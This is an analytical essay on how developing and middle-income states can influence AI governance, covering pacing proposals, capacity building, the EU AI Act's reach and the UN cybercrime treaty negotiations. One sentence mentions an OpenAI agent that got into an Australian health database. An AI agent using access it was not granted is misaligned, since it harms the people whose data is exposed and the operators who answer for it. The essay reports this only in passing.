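Slowing frontier AI development could help states with limited technical capacity. Suppose Belmora, an invented country, needs three years to hire staff and build a laboratory that can test models in its main language. At the current pace, models capable of serious cyber attacks will be available there in two years. If developers took four years instead, the laboratory would open a year before those models arrived.

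It would also delay some benefits. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.4% of output for each year of delay. The actual loss is probably smaller, because much of the gain presumably depends on electricity, internet connections and models that already exist.

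Whether pacing AI development would lock in a hierarchy among states depends on whom it binds. If states banned new training runs above 10^26 operations, the leading developers could keep selling models they had already trained above that limit, while an Indian or Brazilian company approaching it for the first time would have to stop. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, and Pakistan never joined. States could instead forbid anyone to go far beyond the best existing model, which would hold back the leaders and let others with enough chips catch up.

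Most middle-income states are unlikely to train a frontier model under either rule, so access to other people's models matters more to them. A developer that slows its public releases may still supply its newest model to a few governments and companies. A bank in Lagos could then face attackers who have stolen or copied capabilities that its defenders can't buy. Uppsala University (2026) lists the selective withholding of frontier capabilities among the risks of relying on foreign AI. It proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. A slowdown that bound newcomers would also block that plan.

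Dar's objection would be much weaker against a limit that bound the leaders first and came with access to defensive tools for everyone else. The call's signatories say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they don't say how to prevent that.

### Whether small groups escape the deadlock

Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, argued in 2026 that global coordination on AI is blocked. Schwab and colleagues summarise its reasons: private companies hold the data on what models can do, geopolitical rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack enforcement power. On this account, coordination becomes feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where states can build on existing institutions.

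This supports only a small group whose members have legal power over developers. If the United States took part, it could use domestic law to make its developers hand over data and to punish those that refused. The European Union could do something similar for models sold in its market. But the governments behind the September call mostly lack such powers, and adding more such governments would not help much. Leaving out Kenya or Indonesia would not ease the rivalry between Washington and Beijing either. The rivalry would remain in any group that included both, and leaving one out would exclude many of the developers the group needs to cover. On these points, Chatham House's argument is about as strong against most small groups as it is against the UN.

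Despite their rivalry, the United States and China can still agree on some things. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Because the deal has only two members, other states have to rely on those two to pass on any warning that concerns them.

The requirement of a crisis is harder to assess. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database crossed a border, but the damage seems to have been too limited to force the major powers into binding commitments. After a worse incident, states would probably turn to existing bodies, and governments that had joined none of them would again be latecomers.

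## The case for building capacity and rules at home first

Advocates of open forums and advocates of small groups both assume that influence depends mainly on which talks a state joins, and when. Others argue that joining makes little difference to a state that cannot test a model, staff a regulator or pass a law, so it should build those abilities first. One version of this argument comes from scholars of the developing world, who say that unequal resources have turned much participation into a formality. The other comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He argues that states without frontier developers can't constrain those developers in any forum, and should concentrate on how their own people use the models.

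### Why a seat may change little

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) trace weak participation back to primary school. By one estimate they cite, 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. For students who go on to study AI, many of the best courses are in the United States and Britain, and companies in rich countries can pay enough to keep them abroad. That leaves fewer people at home to collect local data or build local systems. Governments then buy systems trained on other countries' data, and the money goes to companies that were already ahead.

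For diplomacy, the most damaging gap in capacity is probably the shortage of technical staff. A ministry with nobody who can read an evaluation report can still send a delegate to Geneva, but that delegate has no basis for disagreeing when the government of a developer's home country says the safety tests were adequate.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe four asymmetries:

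1. Infrastructure: Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. Only about 35% of Kenyans and 41% of Nigerians are online.
2. Capital and models: private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, and 83% of it went to the United States.
3. Regulatory spillover: the European Union spreads its rules through access to its market, the United States through cloud services and chip controls, and China through infrastructure and open models. Many governments combine pieces of all three, and their regulators have to make the pieces fit.
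4. Influence in international bodies: developing countries have the most say in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI bind nobody, and the least in technical standards bodies and export control arrangements.

The data centre figures are a poor measure of computing power, since a small server room and a campus full of AI chips each count as one. China has only 369 data centres, fewer than Germany, although the Paris Peace Forum says it has three times the computing capacity of the European Union. The gap in computing power between Africa and the United States is probably wider than the figures show.

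The fourth asymmetry is the most directly relevant to negotiations. If Cai and Guan are right, a developing country's successes in the General Assembly are a poor guide to its influence over rules that companies must follow. The UN cybercrime treaty is a partial exception, because any member state could negotiate it and it will bind the states that join.

Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", which means helping countries to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. But they also propose a regular summit on AI capability, an international fund, and agreements between countries to recognise one another's testing tools, all of which need a forum. A government that gave up its seats to work on capacity would have fewer places to ask for this help. The South African expert was able to get capacity-building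 into the 2010 cyber report because he or she took part in the negotiations.

Their conclusion also suits China, whose companies sell affordable infrastructure and release open models. Cai and Guan acknowledge the risk of depending on Chinese technology and recommend contract terms that would let a country change supplier. They also note that most developers of open models publish the finished model but not the training data, so a government can adapt the model but not fully audit it. The government also needs chips and engineers to run it.

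### Fudan's four groups of countries

Cai and Guan sort countries by capability and by what their governments mainly want from AI policy. They rate capability as low, medium or medium-high. They use no higher grade because they think no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China across the full range of AI resources.

| Type | Capability | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
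| Development-first | Low to medium | Growth and better public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible guidelines agreed within a region | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Their own rules and infrastructure | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Low | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body | Pacific island states, Caribbean states |

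The grouping helps explain why these countries rarely want the same thing. India can treat AI rules as industrial policy, while Senegal is more likely to treat them as a development aid issue. The grouping also includes countries at different income levels, since Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are rich.

The typology fits individual countries less well. It classes Caribbean states as taking their rules from others, but four months after the report came out, Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit and called for a power to cut off foreign models. Cai and Guan allow that countries can change type, but they treat capability as the main explanation for what governments do, and Barbados changed its behaviour without any obvious change in capability.

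### Leicht's case for governing use

Anton Leicht addressed his January 2026 blog post, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, to AI safety advocates. He thinks they have wasted effort trying to use other countries to pressure American developers.

One of Leicht's reasons is that foreign law gives way under pressure. The EU's AI Act is the leading attempt to bind developers from outside their home country, and he accepts that the safety chapter of its code of practice is an effective way to apply it. But he expects developers to ask the American government to help them escape any rule that becomes a real burden. He is more dismissive of the UN, which he says has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

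Leicht's more interesting argument is that regulating foreign companies through market access works best the first time, while officials handle the matter quietly and few politicians care. Companies then build their systems around the rules, which makes the rules hard to remove. The EU's data protection law succeeded this way. AI is now a major political subject in Washington, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American models. By the same reasoning, a Kenyan rule might attract less opposition than a European one, but Kenya's market gives a developer much less reason to comply.

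Leicht would rather see governments outside the United States and China prepare for AI's effects on their own countries. Leicht argues that they should invest in defences against misuse, because criminals may target countries whose governments have been slow to react. They also need an economic plan. If AI replaces workers in the United States, Washington can tax the developers and redistribute the money, whereas other countries may see their workers' income go to companies abroad. This somewhat overstates the problem, since Kenya has taxed the local revenue of foreign digital companies since 2021. Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

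Leicht mostly has rich countries in mind. He writes about European rearmament as a source of money for defensive technology, and about states with a strong position in the chip supply chain. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that most countries without frontier models will by default take on the risks and get few of the benefits. He proposed that allied democracies build their own models. His interviewer, Tom Reed, put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, roughly Kenya's annual GDP.

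Leicht's advice also depends on countries having access to frontier AI. On his blog, *Threading the Needle*, he argued in February that middle powers should import it, and in May that access would soon be "scarce and selective". If he is right about access, a country could write good rules for using models that no developer will sell it. It would then have to negotiate for access, and would need allies or something to bargain with.

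The argument also depends on a clearer line between development and use than exists. Leicht himself says that a condition for entering an important market amounts to regulating development if the developer must build its model differently to meet it. Mottley's "kill switch" would be a term in a purchase contract, but some developers might have to change their systems to provide one.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

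Schwab and colleagues provide the best available check on both versions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and territories and the European Union. They found 101 documents dealing with general-purpose AI, and recorded what each provided for in four areas:

1. assessing risks big enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious incident;
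2. testing models, or checking claims about them;
3. banning certain uses, capabilities or results, and watching for breaches;
4. reporting serious incidents.

The researchers also recorded missing rules. They entered a "confirmed absence" when they had finished the search for a country, put the results to an outside expert and found nothing in an area. If the search was incomplete, they marked the area as uncertain. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences, so a reader can tell a country without a reporting duty from one that nobody checked. A better search could still find a rule where they recorded an absence, and the study leaves out defence and national security.

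Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions act in at least three areas, though Schwab and colleagues put the number at fifteen in their conclusion. The count of sixteen is generous because it includes EU law for Germany and a bill that has not passed for Chile. Only 85 provisions (22%) are legally binding, and more than half of those come from the European Union and Brazil.

The study's statement that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models seems slightly too strong, because its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding evaluation rule that applies to developers. No middle-income country in the sample has such a rule in force.

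Since 13 of the 19 countries and territories are high-income, the totals say little about states like Kenya. The six middle-income countries look like this, with Chile added because it has drafted similar rules despite being high-income:

| Country | Areas covered, out of four | Binding rules in force | Bill in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 provisions, in criminal, court and election rules | Since 2023 |
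| India | 4 | 1 provision, for online intermediaries | None |
| Kenya | 4 | None | Since 2026 |
| Nigeria | 2 | None | Since 2025 |
| Peru | 1 | A criminal statute | None |
| South Africa | 0 | None | None |
| Chile (high-income) | 3 | None | Since 2024 |

Three of the six middle-income countries have binding rules of their own, as do six of the thirteen high-income countries. The high-income count rises to nine if it includes the EU law that applies in France and Germany and the rules of a financial zone in Dubai. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that poorer countries are less able to legislate. Kenya ranks lowest in the sample for overall weight, but its documents cover all four areas. France ranks highest, and its only binding rules on general-purpose AI are the EU's.

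The bills in Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile would all require developers or other suppliers of AI to assess risks and test their systems. Kenya's and Nigeria's drafts have become more ambitious in less time than either country would have needed to build a frontier laboratory. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian bill from 2023 that did not distinguish between levels of risk, and a Kenyan bill from the same year that critics faulted for weak enforcement. Kenya's newer bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and both countries' newer bills would have a regulator approve AI auditors.

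This fits poorly with Cai and Guan's grouping. They put Kenya and Nigeria in the development-first group, whose members are meant to be wary of adopting costly rules too early. They also put India and Brazil there, though India relies mostly on guidance and Brazil has more binding provisions than any other country in the sample.

But none of the four bills had become law when the study closed. In Chile the obstacle seems to be domestic politics. Academics, companies and civil society groups opposed the government's revised text at public hearings, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the new administration, in office since March 2026, had not backed it. Neither a shortage of computing power nor American pressure appears in their account.

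The critique based on unequal resources is more convincing about what happens after a law passes. Schwab and colleagues recorded what powers regulators have on paper, but not whether they have the staff or money to use them. Kenya could pass its bill and still be unable to tell whether a developer's risk assessment is sound. Most testing bodies elsewhere, by contrast, can examine models but have no power to act on the results.

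### Using the regulators a country already has

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have already made the change Leicht recommends. Most of their rules apply to those who use, buy or distribute AI, and about four in five of the 144 public bodies involved existed before they took on a role in AI. Using existing bodies is cheaper than creating an AI regulator, and it gets quick results because these bodies already oversee the companies concerned.

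Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires them to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. This is one of only three reporting rules in the study that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. India already required organisations to report cyber incidents to its emergency response team within six hours, and the team has now named AI-assisted attacks among the incidents they must report.

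Even a recommendation can work. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had asked companies to be open about their use of AI. The companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. If that account is right, the agency achieved the hardest kind of influence, changing what companies do, without a new law. But it did not have to persuade a frontier developer, and labelling a chatbot takes little effort.

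An existing regulator can act only on the companies it supervises and the events it was set up to handle. Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives a customer working instructions for a cyber attack on somebody else. If no customer data has leaked, the bank's services are still running and nobody has made a suspicious payment, the bank may have no duty to report the incident, and its regulator may have no power to ask the developer why the model produced the instructions.

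The study can't settle Leicht's larger claim that outsiders are unable to constrain developers. Outside the EU and South Korea, hardly any of these states have tried to do so with binding law, so there are few attempts to judge the claim by, and the main evidence is the EU's experience.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe because companies want to sell there. Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people use the phrase loosely for different things. A European law may itself apply to conduct abroad, another country's legislature may copy it, or a company may follow it everywhere for convenience.

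Legislatures have not copied the EU AI Act much. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the main imitator and Canada and Brazil as the only others drafting similar frameworks. Chile's government seems to have borrowed from the Act too, since a Chilean expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted described its revised bill as closely modelled on it. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try out their own versions of a rule and learn from one another.

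Countries that borrowed from the EU AI Act mostly took the part that matters least for frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues found its category of "high-risk" uses in other countries' rules, but no country in their sample had adopted its separate category for general-purpose models by name. Countries also have good reasons not to copy the Act. Okolo and Raji cite critics who say that European rules suit neither the economies nor the enforcement capacity of many developing countries. Priorities can also differ by region. The African Union's AI strategy, for example, gives environmental harm its own category, on a continent with long experience of mining pollution and oil spills.

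Researchers disagree about whether companies will follow EU AI rules in other countries. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that large American technology companies with high-risk systems would be particularly likely to do so. Joel Christoph has since argued that most AI rules will not spread as the EU's data protection law did. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with that law, and afterwards had no reason to run a weaker system for other countries. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers a full risk assessment and Kenyan customers only what Kenyan law requires, at little extra cost.

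Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, writes that a developer's compliance team can choose to prepare its safety documents for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. The second option would help a country like Kenya, whose officials could start from a finished assessment.

Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, is more optimistic about the EU's code of practice. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market costs too much. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) gives this some support. It says that developers will have to meet some EU requirements within the model, that running separate models for different regions often takes too much computing power, and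 that Anthropic has already made a change globally to comply.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may have to alter the model itself. If a developer retrains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, users in Nairobi get the retrained model too, though regulators in Brussels may be the only ones who see the report on how well the refusals work. Other protections may or may not reach users outside Europe. For example, a developer can filter out a model's dangerous answers, but could presumably turn the filter on only for European users.

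All of this assumes that developers feel they have to comply. The code is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that developers who do not sign it must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Leicht therefore wrote his post before the Commission could use those powers. His prediction that the Commission will back down under American pressure may be right, but the earlier delays to the Act are weak evidence for it.

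Even if the EU succeeds, Kenya would get protection without any say in the rules. European officials would decide which dangers matter, and a model that refuses a harmful request in German may answer it in Swahili. Iradukunda suggests that a country could gain some say by recording serious AI incidents under the code's categories of harm and sending the records to the EU's AI Office. The office can demand information from a developer, order a fix or restrict sales of the model in Europe. If the developer then corrected the model for everyone, Kenyan evidence would have changed a frontier developer's conduct.

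This would take people who can investigate and record incidents, and employing them would cost far less than a laboratory. Kenya's 2025 AI strategy promises a channel for reporting incidents, but the government had not set it up by the end of July 2026. Iradukunda also warns that in partnerships like this, the side with more resources tends to choose the agenda and the methods. The AI Office, which is short of staff too, would decide which Kenyan reports to pursue.

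## Whether votes change the text: the UN cybercrime treaty

Supporters of open forums think a vote at the UN is worth having, while Leicht and others think it counts for little when a major power objects. The UN cybercrime treaty is the best available test because its negotiators could outvote one another, unlike negotiators in the cyber security talks. Countries with few technical specialists provided many of the votes that started the negotiation and set its rules, but their effect on which acts the treaty criminalizes is harder to identify.

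### Why the talks began

Russia took part in negotiating the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, and then refused to join it. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that Russia objected to a provision it said weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory. Russia campaigned openly for a UN treaty from 2010 and circulated a full draft in 2017. On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to write a treaty.

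Russia told developing countries that the Budapest Convention served Western interests, whatever the merits of its provisions. Many of those countries were also losing money to crimes they could not investigate. Kiribati's delegate later told the Assembly that his government had sent about half a million dollars abroad to pay for a ship, and the money never reached the builder. When he asked his country's IT specialists whether they could catch the people responsible, they said they could not. A government in that position need not share Russia's views on the internet to want a treaty that promised help from abroad.

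Pavlova and colleagues are openly hostile to those views, and two of them have a stake in the matter. Painter was the first American cyber diplomat, and Ashton-Hart led a technology industry delegation at the treaty talks. But their explanation of why developing countries voted yes fits what Kiribati and the Caribbean states said.

Western governments replied that countries needed training and practical help more than years of negotiation. The European Union said it voted no because states did not agree on what the treaty should cover and because the talks might lower existing standards. Walker, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that many Latin American states also voted no. Several of them, including Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, had already joined the Budapest Convention and so had less to gain from a second treaty.

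The 79 states in favour were 41% of the UN's members, but 57% of the 139 that voted yes or no. If starting the talks had required a two-thirds majority, Russia would have needed 93 votes, and the treaty would probably not exist.

Russia clearly set the agenda. Developing countries supplied much of its majority, but it is less clear that any of them could have put the subject on the agenda alone.

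### The three amendments of May 2021

The committee met from 10 to 12 May 2021 to agree on how it would work. With roughly an hour left, Russia and the United States presented a compromise. The sessions would take place in Vienna, as the Americans and Europeans wanted, but under General Assembly rules, which let a simple majority settle most questions. Governments that had played no part in the deal complained. The chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, said she knew she had the votes to pass it, and the British delegation threatened to leave the negotiations. The session ended without agreement. On 24 May Russia sent a lightly edited version to the General Assembly for a vote two days later, by which time the United States had stopped supporting it.

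The official record of that debate, the UN General Assembly's *71st plenary meeting* (2021), shows how three groups of states rewrote Russia's text in an afternoon.

Brazil proposed amending the voting rule. Russia's delegate had argued that Assembly rules would stop a small group from blocking the work. Brazil answered that a simple majority would deny the right of objection to as many as 49% of members, and that a treaty approved that way might lack the support to be useful. Its amendment required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. It also moved the power to decide that consensus had failed from the chair alone to the committee's bureau of 15 officers from different regions. Russia, China and Cuba said the Assembly's rules already provided for two-thirds votes where needed. Malaysia thought this was a reason to support Brazil, because without a fixed rule delegates would argue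 about which majority applied to each important decision.

The amendment passed by 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions. Mexico, Nigeria, Malaysia and the Philippines joined Brazil in voting for it. India, Kenya, South Africa and Pakistan voted against, and Indonesia abstained. The United States and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the amendment and all 27 EU members voted for it, but it would still have passed by 61 to 42 without the EU's votes. It needed only a simple majority, but its 88 votes were also one more than the 87 out of 130 required under the rule it introduced.

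Haiti spoke for the 14 members of the Caribbean Community, most of which have no mission in Vienna. Its amendment moved three of the six negotiating sessions to New York and strengthened the wording on travel money for developing countries. Austria and Switzerland wanted all the sessions in Vienna. Russia supported Haiti, saying the proposal resembled its own first draft, and Norway said it would accept meetings in New York if Brazil's amendment also passed. Both camps were looking for votes, so neither had much reason to offend 14 states over a venue, and the Assembly accepted Haiti's amendment without a vote. The Caribbean states split on the other two amendments.

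The most basic test of influence is having a seat at the negotiations. Every UN member was entitled to one, but a government with no diplomats in Vienna would have had to fly them in for every session. Funding for that travel remained uncertain because the resolution only urges states to contribute.

Russia's text let any single government exclude a company, university or civil society group that lacked UN accreditation. The British amendment gave the final decision to the whole committee, and passed by 82 to 33 with 43 abstentions. India voted for it this time, while Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia abstained.

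The Assembly then adopted the amended resolution without a vote. Russia's delegate said he regretted the two-thirds rule, which would "significantly complicate" the work.

Brazil and the Caribbean states changed the text by adding wording to the resolution that was not in Russia's draft. They relied on allies and knowledge of procedure, and neither amendment required expertise in investigating cyber attacks. Kiribati's delegate told the Assembly that he had no experts to advise him and was relying on thirty years of experience making laws. He supported the Russian draft and all three amendments.

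### What it takes to block a decision

Under the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted, a two-thirds majority is counted only among representatives "present and voting", so the number of votes needed changes with each vote. Several speakers in May 2021 got this wrong. The British delegate said that blocking a decision would take more than 65 states, the Dutch delegate put a two-thirds majority at 120, and Brazil's own delegate spoke of two-thirds of all members.

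A proposal passes if at least two-thirds of the states voting yes or no vote yes, so opponents need more than a third of those votes to block it. If all 193 members voted, 65 noes would be enough. With 145 votes cast it takes 49, and with 120 it takes 41.

A no vote therefore counts twice as much as a yes. If 100 states are in favour and 50 against, the proposal just passes. If one more state opposed it, its supporters would need two more votes. If one supporter abstained instead, the proposal would fail at 99 to 50, so an undecided state has something to bargain with even if it never intends to vote no.

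Under the two-thirds rule, a proposal needs two votes in favour for every vote against, so large groups of countries have much more power to block a text than to get one adopted. Africa's 54 states could block any proposal with fewer than 108 supporters if they all voted against it, but in May 2021 they split their votes.

### The votes of August 2024

The committee was supposed to finish at a session ending in February 2024. CADE's *Decision postponed on the Cybercrime Convention* reports that states still disagreed about the treaty's scope when that session opened. They could have voted at the end of it, but they arranged another session, which began on 29 July.

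Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024) covers the afternoon of 8 August. It is an automatic transcript, but its vote totals add up. Mebarki asked the committee to approve the text by consensus, and Iran objected. She then announced that the bureau had met at nine that morning and, following the procedure Brazil had introduced, decided that all efforts to reach consensus had been exhausted.

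An argument followed over who had to win the vote. Iran's delegate thought that any paragraph without consensus needed a two-thirds majority to stay in the text, and that whoever had proposed the wording should request the vote. Mebarki ruled that the committee would vote only on a specific proposal from a state, which would need two-thirds to pass. She invited Iran to challenge her ruling, but it declined. Iran therefore had to propose deletions itself, and it proposed seven.

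| What Iran wanted to delete | For | Against | Abstained | Needed to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), which says the treaty does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | 84 |
| "And without right" in Article 14(1), on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 | 95 |
| Article 14(3), which lets states limit that crime to visual material or real people | 51 | 94 | 10 | 97 |
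| "And without right" in Article 16(1), on sharing intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 | 92 |
| Article 16(3), on legal age | 34 | 99 | 19 | 89 |
| Article 24, on conditions and safeguards | 10 | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| Article 40(22), on refusing to help prosecute someone for, say, their religion or political opinions | 25 | 109 | 17 | 90 |

Russia said afterwards that a technical fault had kept its vote on Article 24 out of the count, which would bring the total to 11. "Without right" is a legal term for acting without legal authority. Supporters wanted the phrase so that police, for instance, could handle abusive images as evidence. Iran said that nobody could have a right to such material and that the phrase created a loophole.

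None of the seven proposals won half of the votes, so they would all have failed under a simple-majority rule too. But the chair's ruling probably kept Article 14(3) in the treaty. If the committee had instead voted on whether to keep that paragraph, and each state had taken the same side as it did in the actual vote, the 94 states in favour would have been three short of the 97 needed. The other six provisions would have stayed in the treaty either way.

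Iran may also have been able to ask for a separate vote on part of the text. Under the Assembly's rules, a delegate can request such a vote, and that part must then win approval to stay in. Other states can oppose the request, so it might have failed.

Iran then allowed the whole text to pass, recording its reservations, and the committee approved it without a vote. The 51 states that had wanted Article 14(3) deleted were more than a third of those voting, enough to block the convention if they had all opposed it and the 94 that voted against deletion had supported it. The states that won the paragraph votes therefore still needed the consent of the states that had lost them. Nigeria, which had backed the deletion, only dissociated itself from parts of the article and asked for that to go on record. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, also without a vote.

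### Whether the two-thirds rule made a difference

The treaty Russia got was very different from its draft. According to Pavlova and colleagues, the draft covered almost any offence involving technology, including incitement to "extremist" activities and using data to mislead people. The final convention has a much shorter list of crimes and largely follows the Budapest Convention, which Russia had refused to join. The full headline of the Meduza news article *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* adds that Russia got one on hacking and fraud.

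Russia got some of what it wanted. If another UN treaty already requires a state to punish something, such as drug trafficking, Article 4 requires the state to punish it when people do it online too. The rules on sharing electronic evidence also cover other serious crimes, which New Zealand thought went beyond the treaty's purpose. The title is a compromise as well. The main part uses "cybercrime", as the United States wanted, and the subtitle uses Russia's preferred term, "information and communications technology".

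Brazil's amendment did not change the outcome of any recorded vote. Iran's best total in August 2024 was 51 out of 145, well short of a simple majority. A proposal to add extremism might have done better, since 79 states had voted to start the talks, but that wording never came to a vote at the final session. Its supporters may have held back because they knew they could not get two-thirds.

The rule's effect on who stayed in the negotiation is easier to see. Canada told the Assembly in 2021 that it could not support the resolution without Brazil's amendment, and the United States planned to vote against the text as it stood. If they and the Europeans had walked out, a simple majority might have written a treaty close to Russia's draft, for fewer countries. Walker thought at the time that Russia might have been content with that. With the rule in place they stayed and, according to Pavlova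 and her colleagues, got many Russian proposals rejected by arguing against them in the negotiation.

The same paper also attributes the sudden agreement in 2024 more to fatigue than to a convergence of views. Small countries had pulled officials from their capitals to negotiate, often those who handled everyday requests for help with cybercrime cases. A rule that prevents either side from winning quickly is hardest on states with few specialists.

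Middle-income states were on both sides of most of these arguments, and their requests at the final session had mixed results. CADE's account of the session is the source for the requests below.

| State | What it asked for | What the convention says |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 60 ratifications before the treaty takes effect (Russia wanted 30) | 40 |
| India | "Restriction" of rights in place of "suppression" in Article 6(2) | "Suppression" |
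| Egypt | No list of named rights in Article 6(2) | The list is there |
| Pakistan and Nigeria | An additional protocol to cover more crimes | Protocols are possible, but the treaty needs 60 parties before they can adopt one |
| Mexico and Malaysia | No talk of protocols yet | The same compromise |

Mexico may not have changed the number, since the chair had already proposed a lower one than Mexico wanted. The compromise on protocols gave something to both groups of middle-income states, but each group had richer or more powerful allies who wanted the same thing. Only the drafts between sessions could show who first suggested a particular phrase. On this evidence, the clearest changes that states with limited capacity made to the text are still those to the rules in 2021.

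The Caribbean states were pleased with the outcome. Speaking for them in August 2024, Jamaica singled out the chapter on technical assistance and training, and said that the region's prosecutors and police had helped make the treaty's procedures practical. A criminal law treaty mostly requires legal expertise, which many countries have. Negotiating how to test frontier models would require technical expertise that is much scarcer.

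The convention is much firmer than the cyber norms, because it obliges its parties to make certain acts crimes, while the norms are voluntary. Every UN member could take part in writing it, so its firmness suggests that requiring consensus weakens texts more than open membership does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because negotiators on cybercrime had the Budapest Convention to copy and two decades of experience with it, whereas states had never agreed on binding rules for their own conduct in cyberspace. The treaty also regulates criminals, and a government gives up less by outlawing fraud than by limiting its own spies.

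### Signatures, ratifications and reservations

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention and three had ratified it by 4 December 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it does not yet bind any country, seven years after the vote to start talks.

Three states, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, ratified the treaty between February and April 2026. Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria signed it in Hanoi on the first day, 25 October 2025. Lai (2026), in *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, reported Indonesia's signature in September 2026. In July 2026, the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* did not list India, Kenya or Mexico as signatories. India and Kenya had voted in 2021 to keep the rule that would have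 made a treaty easiest to pass, so a state's votes are a poor guide to whether it will join.

The United States has not signed the treaty. It says it is still reviewing the text, and Pavlova and colleagues think it is unlikely to join. Its absence hurts the treaty more than most states' would, because much of the electronic evidence that investigators need is in the United States.

States that did ratify have also limited how much of the treaty they accept, without having to win a vote to change its text. Qatar declared that it does not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which it finds incompatible with sharia and its national laws. Iran had failed to change two of those articles in August 2024. Azerbaijan will treat some of the listed acts as crimes only if they cause serious harm. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza. Other governments can object to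 a reservation, but they can't make a country prosecute under an article it has refused.

The convention has so far done little to change what powerful states or companies do, which is the hardest test. Its clearest effect may have been on the Budapest Convention, which many more countries joined once the UN talks had begun.

### The deadlock over procedure

The treaty also lacks rules for the Conference of the States Parties, the body through which the countries that have joined are meant to run it. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The negotiating committee, which still exists and is open to all UN members, met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to draft the rules, as Council of Europe papers confirm. That meeting ended in deadlock, though Pavlova and her colleagues describe it as the Conference's first.

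Tennant, who follows the talks for the same organisation as Walker, says the committee disagreed over how far companies, academics and civil society groups could take part in the Conference. Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries, including Colombia, wanted groups with UN accreditation to be admitted automatically. Russia and the African Group, with Egypt as its spokesman, wanted governments to vet outsiders strictly and keep them out of the technical working groups. The new chair, Brazil's ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, offered a compromise on the last day, but the African Group formally rejected it. "Cybercriminals are very happy with the result," he said. The dispute was much the same as the one over the British amendment in 2021.

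The African Group could block every other version but could not get its own adopted. Mexico had more success with drafting, and Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Mexico's proposal on the two disputed rules became the basis for further negotiation. The terms were still in dispute by late November. Funding is also short, and Viet Nam had to pay for some of the interpreters in January.

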